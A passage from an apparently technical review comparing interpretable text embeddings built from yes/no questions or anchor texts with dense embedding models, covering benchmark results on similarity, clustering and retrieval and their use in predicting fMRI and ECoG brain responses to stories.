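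The sparse versions also lost less performance than the unrestricted one on collections they hadn't been trained on, especially those least like CURE. Limiting the number of active features seems to reduce overfitting to the training collection.

One of their examples shows the features separating a relevant passage from a related one. The query asks how kidney stones affect quality of life. The top passage answers it, while another passage, ranked sixth, is about scores of patients treated for kidney stones and isn't relevant. Four features have these values:

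| Feature | Query | Relevant passage | Related passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 |

If the vectors have length 1, multiplying the query's values by a passage's and adding the products gives these features' contribution to the similarity. That contribution is 0.59 for the relevant passage and 0.42 for the other. Most of the difference comes from quality of life and kidney stones, which makes sense. But "pandemic impact" also raises the relevant passage's similarity, although neither the query nor the quoted part of the passage mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond to the idea of an impact on people's lives, in which case its label is misleading.

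In another example, the right passage ranks only 23rd. The query is about laboratory monitoring of newborns on retinoids, a class of drugs, and a wrong passage matches it better on laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance. A reader can see why the search failed, but the contrastive training didn't prevent the failure.

A contrastive loss can also work without labelled pairs. In the version in *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), each input serves as its own match and the other inputs in the batch serve as the wrong answers:

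L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ · zᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ)) ]

B is the number of inputs in the batch. The loss falls when different inputs have fewer active features in common, and in the experiments fewer features remained permanently unused. Because the values in z can't be negative, a theorem from earlier work implies that, under mild conditions, only one set of features minimises this kind of loss. This addresses the problem with rotating dense vectors, since a rotation like the earlier one of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) produces a negative number, which the method doesn't allow. Someone still has to work out what each feature means.

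*iBERT* (2025) builds interpretable parts into the encoder itself, representing each input as a mixture of a few reusable "sense vectors". It matches or beats dense baselines on several tests of style and meaning, but here too, what each sense means can be worked out only after training.

None of the four main question-embedding systems trains its answers on pairs of texts. Such training could improve search results while making the answers less accurate. For example, if many people who search for blood pressure want articles on heart disease, a head for "Does the text mention blood pressure?" could lower a contrastive loss by outputting yes for articles that never mention it. Training only the weights with InfoNCE, and keeping the answers fixed, would avoid this. It would need little more than the labelled queries that Benara and colleagues already had.

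## How close question embeddings come to dense ones on standard tests

Sun and colleagues tested CQG-MBQA on seven datasets for each of the three standard tests. They compared it with ten dense models on STS and seven on clustering and retrieval. The table gives averages for four of the dense models, the readable alternatives, and Oda and colleagues' 2026 rebuild of CQG-MBQA.

| Embedding | STS | Clustering | Retrieval |
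|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | 85.93 | 42.11 | 60.00 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (dense) | 82.31 | 43.07 | 62.14 |
| Sentence-BERT, newer version (dense) | 80.02 | 38.87 | 51.50 |
| SimCSE, supervised version (dense) | 79.86 | 31.03 | 27.49 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 79.28 | 38.16 | 30.93 (six datasets) |
| CQG-MBQA, original | 77.60 | 35.48 | 30.30 |
| Adapted QA-Emb | 65.20 | 29.02 | 17.03 |
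| Bag of words | 56.22 | 10.61 | 23.95 |
| BM25 | – | – | 47.97 |

The rebuilt version's retrieval average leaves out one dataset, a collection of news articles. On the other six, the original CQG-MBQA averages 29.97, about one point below the rebuilt version. BM25 averages 43.23 and AnglE 56.19.

On STS, the original scores eight points below AnglE. In retrieval, it scores half as high as AnglE and far below BM25, which dates from the 1990s.

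The rebuilt version's improvements are uneven. Nearly half of the STS gain comes from one dataset, STS12, where the score rose from 69.21 to 74.95. On SciFact, a retrieval dataset of scientific claims, the score fell from 32.80 to 25.16. The two builds follow the same method but differ by 1.7 points on STS, and removing parts of the method lowered Sun and colleagues' scores by only 1.0 to 2.3 points. A difference of a point or two in these tables is therefore weak evidence for any one design choice.

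### Comparable to which dense models?

Sun and colleagues call the quality of their embeddings "comparable to many advanced black-box models", meaning dense ones. This is true for some models and tasks but not others.

On STS, the original CQG-MBQA scores higher than five of the ten dense models: GloVe (2014), which averages fixed word vectors; the Universal Sentence Encoder (2018); BERT; the original Sentence-BERT (2019); and the unsupervised version of SimCSE (2021). The other five score 2.3 to 8.3 points higher than the original CQG-MBQA, but the rebuilt version comes within a point of three of them. "Comparable" is fair here if it refers to dense models from around 2021.

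The lead over the original Sentence-BERT is only 0.9 points, and Sun and colleagues took that model's score from its 2019 paper instead of running the test themselves. *ReverseEOL* (2026), which evaluates other embeddings on the same seven STS datasets, reports that two widely used evaluation programs give inconsistent results on them. A lead this small could therefore come from a difference in evaluation software.

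On clustering, the original scores higher than four of the seven dense models but 3.4 points lower than the newer Sentence-BERT. The rebuilt version scores 0.7 points lower than that model.

In retrieval it also outscores four of the seven dense models, but those four (GloVe, BERT and the two versions of SimCSE) are poor choices for a search engine. BERT averages 11.21, less than half the score of a bag of words. The other three, which someone might use for search, outscore it by 21 to 32 points.

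Oda and colleagues repeat the claim more broadly, saying CQG-MBQA's embeddings are comparable to those of black-box methods in general. In their retrieval results, the rebuilt version scores 17 points below the newer Sentence-BERT and 25 below AnglE.

### The loss against the encoder underneath

The most informative dense model to compare with CQG-MBQA is its own encoder, UAE-Large-V1, which Sun and colleagues name in their appendix and list as "AnglE" in their results. Oda and colleagues use the same model. The heads that answer the questions receive only AnglE's vector, so their answers can't contain information about the text that the vector lacks.

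When CQG-MBQA outscores a weaker dense model, the lead can come from AnglE's training rather than from the questions. On STS, AnglE scores 10.5 points above the unsupervised SimCSE, while CQG-MBQA, which turns AnglE's vectors into yes/no answers, scores only 2.2 points above it. Turning the vectors into answers therefore lost 8.3 points, and the remaining lead isn't evidence that yes/no answers represent meaning better than SimCSE's dense vectors do.

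These are the losses on all three tests, using the same six retrieval datasets for both versions:

| | STS | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |
| Loss, original CQG-MBQA | 8.33 | 6.63 | 26.22 |
| Loss, rebuilt CQG-MBQA | 6.65 | 3.95 | 25.26 |

A one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on every test, so this comparison sets a bag of words at 0% and AnglE at 100%. On that scale, the rebuilt version reaches 78% on STS, 87% on clustering and 22% on retrieval.

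AnglE's scores are not a strict upper limit, because cosine similarity is only one way to use the information in a vector, and the heads might emphasize the parts that matter more for a given test. Some readable embeddings do slightly better than their own encoder on clustering, as the medical results below show, but the encoder scores higher in most of these comparisons.

The limit also applies only to systems with heads. A language model that reads the text and answers the questions directly, as in the main version of QA-Emb, doesn't depend on an encoder. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Oda and colleagues report benchmark scores for their questions answered this way. Such scores would show how much of the loss comes from the heads and how much from the questions. One STS dataset would be enough for a first look. The test part of STS-B has 1,379 sentence pairs, so asking 9,614 questions about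 each sentence would take 26.5 million answers, which would cost about $82 at the price Sun and colleagues paid for their training answers.

### Why retrieval loses most

AnglE scores higher than BM25 on all seven retrieval datasets. Its vectors therefore contain what a search needs, and most of it disappears when the heads turn them into answers. The size of the loss varies a great deal between datasets:

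| Dataset | What the search must find | CQG-MBQA | Bag of words | BM25 | AnglE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | The counterargument to an argument | 47.75 | 34.25 | 49.28 | 66.15 |
| NewsSpectrum | The article under a headline | 32.30 | 23.95 | 76.42 | 82.87 |
| SciFact | The evidence for or against a scientific claim | 32.80 | 47.36 | 68.70 | 74.07 |
| NFCorpus | Medical documents | 9.74 | 21.51 | 32.08 | 38.65 |

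CQG-MBQA comes close to BM25 on ArguAna, where the query is an argument and the target is about the same subject, so questions about the subject help a lot. It scores 44 points below BM25 on the news articles, and below even a bag of words on the two scientific collections.

The likely reason is that names, numbers and rare terms have no question of their own. For the headline "Ortega resigns as mayor after budget vote", CQG-MBQA may well have questions about local politics, resignations and public spending. The right article will get a yes for all of them, but so will many other articles about local politics. The name "Ortega" distinguishes the right article, and no question covers that name. BM25 gives a word like that a high weight because it is rare.

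Contrastive question generation makes this gap almost unavoidable. A name that occurs in only three texts of a cluster can't be in all six of the prompt's positives, and even if it did lead to a question, that question would score low on the probes. Covering every name, drug and product code would turn the embedding back into a bag of words, with millions of questions, most of them answered yes for only a handful of texts.

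Adding more questions of the usual kind doesn't seem to solve the problem. The rebuilt version has 16,419 questions instead of 9,614, yet it does worse than the original on SciFact and slightly worse on NFCorpus and on FiQA, a collection of financial questions. (It also trained each head on a tenth as many texts, which may explain part of this.)

Queries also differ from documents in length and form. A long document gets yes answers to many questions about details that a seven-word query leaves out, such as the blood pressure thresholds in the earlier example.

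Finally, small errors lower retrieval scores much more than STS scores. Suppose an embedding ranks the relevant document above a random irrelevant one 99.9% of the time. Among 5,000 documents, about five irrelevant ones will rank above the relevant one, so it comes sixth and adds only 0.36 to the score instead of 1. Among 100,000 documents, about a hundred will rank above it, and it adds nothing. An embedding that loses fine distinctions can still put sentence pairs in roughly the right order, but it will often fail to rank one document above thousands of others.

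Someone who wants readable search results could use BM25 for the rare words and the questions for the rest. In the small test by Benara and colleagues, that combination did slightly better than BM25 alone.

### Medical texts

QIME's questions cover only medicine, so fewer important terms should lack a question. Tang and colleagues report scores for both QIME and its encoder, MedEmbed. The table also includes EmbeddingGemma, a general dense model from 2025.

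| Embedding | Clustering (five datasets) | BIOSSES | Retrieval (six datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed (dense) | 44.58 | 86.99 | 49.37 |
| EmbeddingGemma (dense) | 42.94 | 80.46 | 40.40 |
| QIME, best version | 44.90 | 79.66 | 41.10 |
| QIME, version with heads | 43.61 | 61.88 | 32.15 |
| CQG-MBQA | 41.07 | 54.97 | 26.40 |
| Adapted QA-Emb | 33.87 | 46.43 | 17.86 |
| Bag of words, weighted | 19.84 | 68.78 | 20.14 |

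On clustering, QIME's best version scores 0.3 points above its encoder. It is ahead by at most one point on four of the five datasets and 1.3 points behind on the fifth, a set of COVID-19 papers. Tang and colleagues say it surpasses the dense medical models, but it is safer to call this a tie with MedEmbed, since k-means gives slightly different groups depending on where it starts and the paper reports no repeated runs. A tie is still a good result for vectors with 256 ones and thousands of zeros.

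The retrieval score drops by 8.3 points, with a loss on every dataset. QIME keeps 83% of its encoder's score, while CQG-MBQA keeps about half of AnglE's score in the general tests. The two figures come from different datasets, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

QIME's best version also has a higher retrieval average than ten of the eleven dense models in the paper. It ranks that high despite scoring 8.3 points below MedEmbed, the dense model it is built on, because MedEmbed is nine points ahead of the next-best dense model.

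The version with heads, in which a 1 still means yes, falls much further behind MedEmbed, by 17 points on retrieval and 25 on BIOSSES. The best medical results therefore come from vectors that are less readable.

BIOSSES has only 100 pairs, so its scores are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 71 to 86 for QIME's score of 79.66 and about 81 to 91 for MedEmbed's score. Both models rated the same pairs, so the difference between them is more certain than it looks from the overlapping intervals, but the gap could easily be 3 points or 12.

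Weighted word counts score 68.78 on BIOSSES, above both CQG-MBQA's 54.97 and QIME's version with heads. On the general STS datasets, they score 21 points below CQG-MBQA. Word counts may do better on BIOSSES because two biomedical sentences about the same finding usually repeat the name of a gene or a drug, which word counts capture, while many of CQG-MBQA's general questions would get the same answer for every sentence in the test. BIOSSES has only 100 pairs, and the intervals are about 39 to 68 for CQG-MBQA and 56 to 78 for word counts, so a larger test might show a smaller difference.

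### Anchor texts instead of questions

The losses so far could come from readability itself or from the use of yes/no questions. The embedding by Wang and colleagues, called LDIR, helps to separate the two because its dimensions are readable in a different way. Its 500 anchor texts come from the same collection that CQG-MBQA used, and the i-th number is

vᵢ(x) = cos(h(aᵢ), h(x))

where aᵢ is the i-th anchor and h is the encoder. With AnglE as the encoder, the results are directly comparable with those of CQG-MBQA:

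| Embedding | STS | Clustering | Retrieval (six datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors | 82.82 | 38.67 | 46.68 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 79.28 | 38.16 | 30.93 |

On STS and retrieval, LDIR falls short of dense embeddings by less than half as much as question embeddings do, and on clustering by about the same amount. Its average retrieval score is higher than BM25's 43.23, but it doesn't beat BM25 on NFCorpus or SciFact, where rare terms matter most. Reducing the number of anchors to 200 lowers each of the three averages by about a point or less.

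So little is lost because LDIR describes the same vector using a different set of directions. If h(x) has length 1, its cosine with an anchor is a weighted sum of its own numbers, with the anchor's numbers as the weights. The two texts in the earlier rotation example had the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With two anchors whose vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the texts become (0.80, −0.60) and (0.96, 0.28). Each number now refers to an anchor, but the similarity is still 0.6.

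It stays exactly the same here only because the anchors are at right angles. Real anchors aren't, and 500 of them can't preserve everything in a vector of 1,024 numbers. With at least 1,024 sufficiently different anchors, one could reconstruct the direction of AnglE's vector exactly.

How much LDIR loses also depends on the encoder. With the newer Sentence-BERT, it loses 1.5 points on STS and 5.1 on retrieval, and gains 0.5 on clustering. With an embedding model based on ModernBERT, it loses 5.6 points on STS, 14.9 on retrieval and 8.1 on clustering.

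Part of LDIR's advantage over question embeddings comes from its decimal values. When Wang and colleagues replaced each vector's 25 highest values with 1 and the rest with 0, the STS average fell from 82.82 to 75.87, below both versions of CQG-MBQA. They also report 80.07 for 0/1 vectors compared by the Dice coefficient, another measure of overlap. If every vector had exactly 25 ones, Dice and cosine would rank all pairs identically, so the second experiment must have used a different rule for choosing the ones. Rounding therefore lowers the average by about three to seven points, depending on the method.

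Dense models can also learn to tolerate rounding. The page for Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano* (2026), a small dense model, describes its embeddings as robust when each number is rounded to one of two values. So question embeddings probably do badly at retrieval more because of which questions are chosen and which ones get a yes than because of the 0/1 format.

### Can people read anchors?

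Wang and colleagues themselves rate LDIR's interpretability "medium" and that of question embeddings "high". Oda and colleagues object that people may interpret such numbers differently. Tang and colleagues add that anchors are long and varied, which makes them tiring to read.

Tang and colleagues' example of the patient with lung cancer supports these objections. LDIR's three closest anchors are a personal story about chest pain and a positive pregnancy test (0.532), an explanation of thickened lung membranes (0.521), and a description of people born under the star sign Cancer (0.497). A doctor could guess why each one is close, but none identifies what matters about this patient.

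This example makes LDIR look worse than necessary. The anchors clearly come from a general collection, while QIME's questions come from medical papers. Anchors from the same medical papers would probably look much more sensible. Anchors also don't need to be long. Wang and colleagues removed long texts for their main experiments and found that anchors of up to 100 tokens work better than longer ones. The selection method may partly explain why the anchors are odd, since farthest point sampling tends to find unusual texts. Random selection did about as well once there were 800 anchors.

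Wang and colleagues give an example with four anchors, two about language processing and two about antennas. A paper title about recognising names in text scores 0.76 and 0.53 on the language anchors and 0.38 and 0.36 on the antenna anchors. The scores are correctly higher on the language anchors, so a reader can tell roughly what the title is about. But it is hard to say what a score of 0.38 on an antenna anchor means for a paper that has nothing to do with antennas.

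They also tried to make the numbers more specific by using separate encoders for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. This version averaged 61.39 on three STS datasets, compared with 74.44 for CQG-MBQA and 81.38 for ordinary LDIR with AnglE and 500 anchors. Splitting similarity into named aspects lowered the score far more than going from AnglE embeddings to anchors did.

A reader can check the answer to "Does the text mention a drug?" against the text, but can't check whether the text is really 0.497 similar to a paragraph about a star sign. Better anchors wouldn't remove this advantage of questions. QIME's best version has the same weakness as anchor methods, since it also selects dimensions by closeness. It is in effect an anchor method that uses short questions as anchors and rounds the 256 selected values up to 1. Its medical scores are close to LDIR's, which fits this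 description.

### Dense models in late 2026

AnglE had the highest STS average in the 2024 comparison, but dense models have since become much larger and better. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) analyses rankings on the English STS datasets, including six of the seven used for CQG-MBQA. The leading group on those six is Octen-Embedding-8B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Qwen3-Embedding-4B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models have about 4 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while AnglE has about a third of a billion.

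Most developers now report results on a newer English version of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which has 41 tasks instead of 56. Future AGI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, lists selected models from the top ten as of October 14, 2026. Among them, the closed model ingot-8b-r3 has the highest average score, 75.98, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B has 75.23. Future AGI also warns that some models saw more of the test tasks during training than others, which can inflate their scores.

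Small models score only a little lower. Jina AI reports 71.0 for its model with 239 million parameters, fewer than AnglE has. In October 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues) reported averages between 68.5 and 71.1 for four models with under a billion parameters. It excluded models trained on more than a quarter of the test data.

For retrieval alone, Wizwand's *Retrieval on MTEB eng v2*, a page that collects published results, lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 69.4. Some recent dense models score much lower. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained dense models under matched conditions to compare two designs, not to top a leaderboard. Their best English model, with a billion parameters, averages 44.90 on the benchmark's retrieval tasks and 79.78 on STS. At least on STS, someone could therefore support the claim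 that a question embedding is comparable to a dense model from 2026 by choosing which dense model to compare it with.

The gap between question embeddings and the best dense models has almost certainly grown. It can't be calculated directly, because none of the four main question-embedding systems has a published average on the newer benchmark, and scores on the old and new versions can't be compared directly. Between 2024 and 2026, the published STS average for question embeddings rose from 77.6 to 79.3 and the retrieval average rose by one point, with the same underlying encoder. Over the same period, the best dense models improved well beyond the ones that already outscored CQG-MBQA. The gap between question embeddings and their underlying encoder fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points on STS and from 6.6 to 4.0 on clustering, but barely changed on retrieval.

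Building the questions on a newer encoder might improve results on STS and clustering, where the answers already preserve most of AnglE's performance. Improvement isn't guaranteed, since GTE and Stella, two encoders with good benchmark scores of their own, produced worse question embeddings than AnglE did. In retrieval, the answers lose nearly half of AnglE's score, and a better encoder can't supply the missing questions about names and numbers.

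## Predicting brain responses to language

Question embeddings often fail in a search because no question covers the name that identifies the right document. Neuroscientists can use them to predict brain responses to language, a task that depends much less on names. If a small area of the brain becomes more active whenever a story mentions a place, a question about places should help predict its activity, whichever town the story mentions.

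The measurements come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, and a scanner detects the change a few seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number for each. QA-Emb uses recordings of people listening to stories. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) made most of these recordings public. In that dataset, the voxels are 2.6 millimetres wide and the scanner took one image every two seconds. Each person's data cover about 100,000 voxels.

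An encoding model is a regression that predicts a voxel's activity from features of what the person hears. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treat each set of features as a hypothesis. If the features predict the voxel's activity during stories that were not used to fit the model, the voxel represents some of the same information as the features.

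Dense vectors from language models predict brain responses well, but they don't show researchers whether a voxel is responding to food, places or numbers in a story. Traditional experiments avoid this problem by testing one idea at a time, for example by comparing responses to sentences about places with responses to other sentences. Researchers can use named features to test hundreds of such ideas on one set of recordings.

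The established readable features, Eng1000, give every word 985 numbers. Each number reflects how often the word occurs near one particular other word, so "nurse" would score high on "hospital". But a word has the same numbers in every sentence.

### From a story to a prediction

Three people listened to 79 or 82 stories each, mostly autobiographical ones from podcasts. Benara and colleagues put this at more than 20 hours per person. However, they also give the number of images as 27,449, which at two seconds each is about 15 hours, close to the 949 minutes that LeBel and colleagues list. The procedure has five steps:

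1. **Answer the questions.** At every word of a story, language models answer all 674 questions about the latest ten words.
2. **Match the scanner's timing.** People speak about six words in the time the scanner takes one image. A method called Lanczos resampling combines the answers at nearby words into one value per question and image.
3. **Allow for the delay.** Blood flow responds slowly, so the program adds 4, 8 or 12 copies of the features, each shifted back by one more image.
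4. **Fit the regression.** The program first compresses the 100,000 voxels into 100 patterns of activity, which saves computing time. Ridge regression then predicts the strength of each pattern.
5. **Test it.** The model predicts the responses to two new stories (639 images, or 21 minutes). The program converts the patterns back into voxels and computes the correlation between predicted and measured activity in each one.

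The prediction for voxel v at image t is

ŷᵥ(t) = Σᵢ Σ_d w(v, i, d) × aᵢ(t − d)

where aᵢ(t − d) is the resampled answer to question i, d images earlier, and w(v, i, d) is its weight. Suppose a voxel's weights for a question about places are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 at delays of two, four, six and eight seconds. If the resampled answer is 1 for a single image and 0 otherwise, the predicted activity rises by 0.1 after two seconds and by 0.4 after four, then fades. With eight delays, 674 questions give every voxel 5,392 weights.

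As LeBel and colleagues describe it, the filter used for resampling in step 2 adds up the answers instead of averaging them, so the values rise when the speaker talks faster. A question answered yes for every fragment therefore measures the speed of speech, though it would be a harmless constant in most regressions. According to *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), word rate and position in the story can strongly affect how well language models seem to predict brain activity. QA-Emb was not compared with a model that uses word rate alone. It does avoid another problem the same paper mentions, the shuffling of brain images from the same story between training and test data.

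### How QA-Emb compares with Eng1000 and dense embeddings

The average correlation across all voxels and all three people is 0.116. A prediction with that correlation accounts for only 1.3% of the variation in a voxel's activity. Low averages are normal here because many voxels have little to do with language and the measurements are noisy. Researchers can estimate the noise by playing the same story several times, since no model of the story can predict variation that differs from one playing to the next. The published averages are not corrected for noise.

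In their May 2024 preprint, Benara, Singh and colleagues reported that QA-Emb scored 26% higher than Eng1000, 5% higher than BERT (a dense encoder from 2018) and 7% lower than the best LLaMA model. The final NeurIPS version, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, has a different title and a revised discussion of earlier work but reports the same results.

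The appendix shows how much the comparison depends on the number of delays. For LLaMA, this table uses the layer with the highest average in each column:

| Features | 4 delays | 8 delays | 12 delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb, 674 questions | – | 0.116 | – |
| LLaMA, best layer | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| BERT | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Eng1000 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

With eight delays, QA-Emb scores higher than every LLaMA layer reported in the appendix. LLaMA's lead comes from letting cross-validation choose the layer and the delays. For one person, the same LLaMA layer scores 0.095 with four delays and 0.048 with eight, so a difference of 5% or 7% between models is weak evidence that one is better.

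The 26% gain over Eng1000 also seems to depend on the number of delays. It matches the scores when both models use eight delays, 0.116 for QA-Emb and 0.092 for Eng1000. But the paper's distillation table gives averages of 0.114 and 0.097, a gain of 18%. Eng1000's three scores in that table match those for 12, 4 and 8 delays, so the researchers apparently chose the number separately for each person. The paper describes this procedure, so 18% is the better estimate. The gain varies between people, from 5% to 29%.

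The reported standard errors are all below 0.001, but they reflect variation among tens of thousands of voxels, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There were only three listeners and two test stories, and using different people or stories could easily change the averages by more than 0.001.

In the listener with the highest scores, 29 questions were enough to match Eng1000, reaching 0.122 compared with 0.118 for all 985 Eng1000 features and 0.141 for all 674 questions. The Benara and colleagues conference slides list 35 questions instead of 29. The published comparison is for one person, and the margin is small.

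Distillation reduces accuracy only slightly here. The small model trained to reproduce the answers scores 0.111 with yes/no answers and 0.113 with probabilities, compared with 0.114 for the original. The gain from probabilities comes entirely from one person, whose score rises from 0.132 to 0.142.

About one in nine of the small model's answers differs from the larger model's, but Benara and colleagues point out that each prediction combines many questions and many fragments. With six words per image and four delays, more than 16,000 answers contribute to each predicted value, so random errors largely cancel out. Systematic errors don't, but the regression can adapt to them. If a model wrongly labels all quantitative texts as math research, the regression fits the brain's response to quantitative texts, and the prediction may be good even though the question describes the feature wrongly.

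### What a map of question weights shows

Researchers map where a question matters by colouring each point on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to the point's weight for that question. Benara and colleagues show these maps for three questions from the 29-question model in two of the listeners.

- "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" has high weights in the occipital place area and the retrosplenial cortex, two regions that also respond to pictures of places.
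- "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" produces a map much like the language network, the set of areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to made-up words.
- "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" has its high weights mainly in the right hemisphere. Earlier research offers no strong explanation for this pattern, so it may be a new finding or an accident of the method.

The first two maps are encouraging because the regression used no information about these regions. But a weight is the change in the prediction when only one answer changes, which rarely happens in real stories. A sentence that describes a kitchen often also mentions objects, actions and people.

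The two nearly identical questions about locations split a weight between them and rank last of the 29, at 0.547 and 0.545 on a scale where the top question has 1. If one were missing, the other would probably get close to their sum, about 1.09, and move to the top of the list. A question's rank therefore depends on which other questions are on the list.

A negative weight can also mislead. Suppose a voxel responds by 1 when a sentence names a place and by 0 otherwise, and the list has these two questions:

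- Does the sentence name a place or describe a setting?
- Does the sentence describe a setting without naming a place?

Weights of +1 on the first question and −1 on the second predict the voxel's response perfectly. A sentence about an unnamed kitchen gets a yes to both questions, so the weights cancel to 0. The map for the second question would be negative at this voxel, which would suggest that descriptions of settings lower its activity, although they have no effect on it.

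A public review in *Open reviews* (2026) generalises this point. Just as dense vectors can be rotated without changing their similarities, the questions can be mixed into new features that predict equally well but have quite different weights. The questions are convenient for the experimenter, but they aren't necessarily the features the brain uses. In the later study that the review discusses, participants were only listening, yet early visual areas have positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, and the reviewer asks what that could mean.

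Variance partitioning shows more clearly whether a particular question matters, by comparing the full model with one that leaves the question out. Suppose 29 questions explain 5% of a voxel's variance, the other 28 explain 4.8%, and the question alone explains 3%. Its unique share is only 0.2 points, and the other 2.8 points could equally be attributed to questions that overlap with it. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for whole sets of features.

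### A later study with 35 questions

Several of the same researchers built a new list of questions in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello et al., 2025). They started with 606 questions, most written by GPT-4 and the rest by hand. They then used stability selection, which repeats the fitting on random parts of the data and keeps the questions it consistently selects. This left 35, mostly about touch, space and vision, numbers, planning, communication, and beliefs or values.

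For the original three listeners, the 35 questions have an average correlation of 0.097, which is 13.9% above the best Eng1000 score. The Eng1000 score is therefore about 0.085, lower than in the 2024 paper, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

Singh and colleagues then added five people whose data had not been used to choose the questions, with about five hours of recordings each. Across all eight people, the 35 questions outperformed LLaMA by 12.0%. With only five stories per person for training, the lead grew to 43%. The reviewer estimates from the graph that the correlations behind the 43% lead are only about 0.015 and 0.025.

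This reverses the 2024 result, in which LLaMA was 7% ahead. The reviewer finds the work solid but names several choices that may have favoured the short list:

- **Context.** LLaMA received only ten words at a time. This matches what the questions cover, but it removes one of a language model's main strengths.
- **Compression.** The regression again predicted 100 patterns instead of individual voxels, which may suit a model with few features.
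- **Repeated test stories.** The researchers averaged the responses to 5 or 10 playings of the same story. This reduces noise, but people may process a story differently once they know how it ends.
- **Selection.** The 35 questions apparently came from the full training data, even for the test with five stories. If so, the short list benefited from far more data than that test allowed for fitting.

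The average also hides differences between people. According to the review, LLaMA is clearly better for one of the three original listeners, and the questions are better for the other two. For one of those two, the advantage disappears when the regression predicts all the voxels directly.

The reviewer doesn't expect any of this to change the results dramatically, and would accept the claim that 35 questions perform about as well as LLaMA and are easier to interpret. That claim is the safest reading of both studies. Even on that reading, question embeddings do much better at predicting brain responses than at retrieval.

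Singh and colleagues also asked researchers to rate how important each question would be for predicting brain responses. Only 12 people replied. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the questions' actual ranking, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.071). Questions about technical terms and cultural references predicted brain responses much better than the experts expected.

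### Checking the maps with new stories

An encoding model can find only correlations in the stories people heard. To test a map more directly, researchers can write new stories that emphasise one property at a time. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method in which a language model writes a story whose paragraphs each stress a different topic. If a voxel really responds to places, its activity should rise during the paragraphs about places.

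Singh and colleagues ran this test on one listener with two hours of such stories, partly reusing earlier recordings. They also compared the maps with those of the other listeners and with Neurosynth, a database that links keywords in brain-imaging papers to the brain locations those papers report. A correlation of 1 would mean two maps have the same pattern.

| Each question's map compared with | Mean correlation |
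|---|---|
| Neurosynth, for the 27 questions with a matching keyword | 0.17 |
| Responses to the new stories, whole cortex | 0.16 |
| Responses to the new stories, best-predicted 1% of voxels | 0.43 |
| Average map of the other two listeners | 0.30 |

Nearly all the individual correlations are positive, so the maps aren't just noise, but most of the correlations are weak. Even in the best-predicted voxels, only 8 of the 35 questions have a statistically significant match with the responses to the new stories. Some of the keywords also fit badly. For instance, studies tagged "time" may be about timing a movement rather than hearing about time.

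The average responses to the new stories would differ somewhat from the weights even with perfect measurements. A paragraph full of places also describes scenes and journeys, and the average response includes the effects of all of these, whereas a weight is supposed to exclude whatever the other 34 questions account for. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect this difference rather than a failure of the maps.

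New stories can also separate properties that usually occur together. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes three neighbouring regions that all respond to places. At first, stories written for one region also activated the others. The researchers then had the language model write stories intended to activate one region but not its neighbours, and found that the retrosplenial cortex responds more to names such as Tokyo than to places in general. A single question about locations could not have shown this, though an additional question about place names might have.

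Singh and colleagues also tried the 35 questions on electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on or in the brain and tracks activity much faster than fMRI. Nine people with a total of 1,268 electrodes had listened to a 30-minute podcast. The model answered each question about the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last three seconds, giving 105 features. The researchers then added measurements of the sound.

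On ECoG, the combined model roughly matches GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, at many time lags. The reviewer adds that without the sound measurements, the questions are among the weakest models in the comparison. These results are more modest than those claimed in the paper's abstract and on Microsoft's project page, *automated brain explanations*, which both say that the questions outperform existing baselines on ECoG as well.

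The ECoG model could often predict brain activity that occurred before a word began, but this doesn't show that the listener's brain was anticipating the word. Antonello points out in *Language Models* that neighbouring words are statistically related, so activity driven by the words already spoken can seem to reflect the next one.

### Decoding pictures from answers

The same idea works in reverse, predicting answers from brain activity. *One Question at a Time*, by Cammarota, Ferrante and Toschi, uses 214 yes/no questions about images, such as "Is there a person?" and "Is it outdoors?" One ridge regression estimates the answers from the voxels of someone looking at a picture. A second turns the estimated answers into the dense image vector that an existing program, BrainDiffuser, uses to reconstruct the picture.

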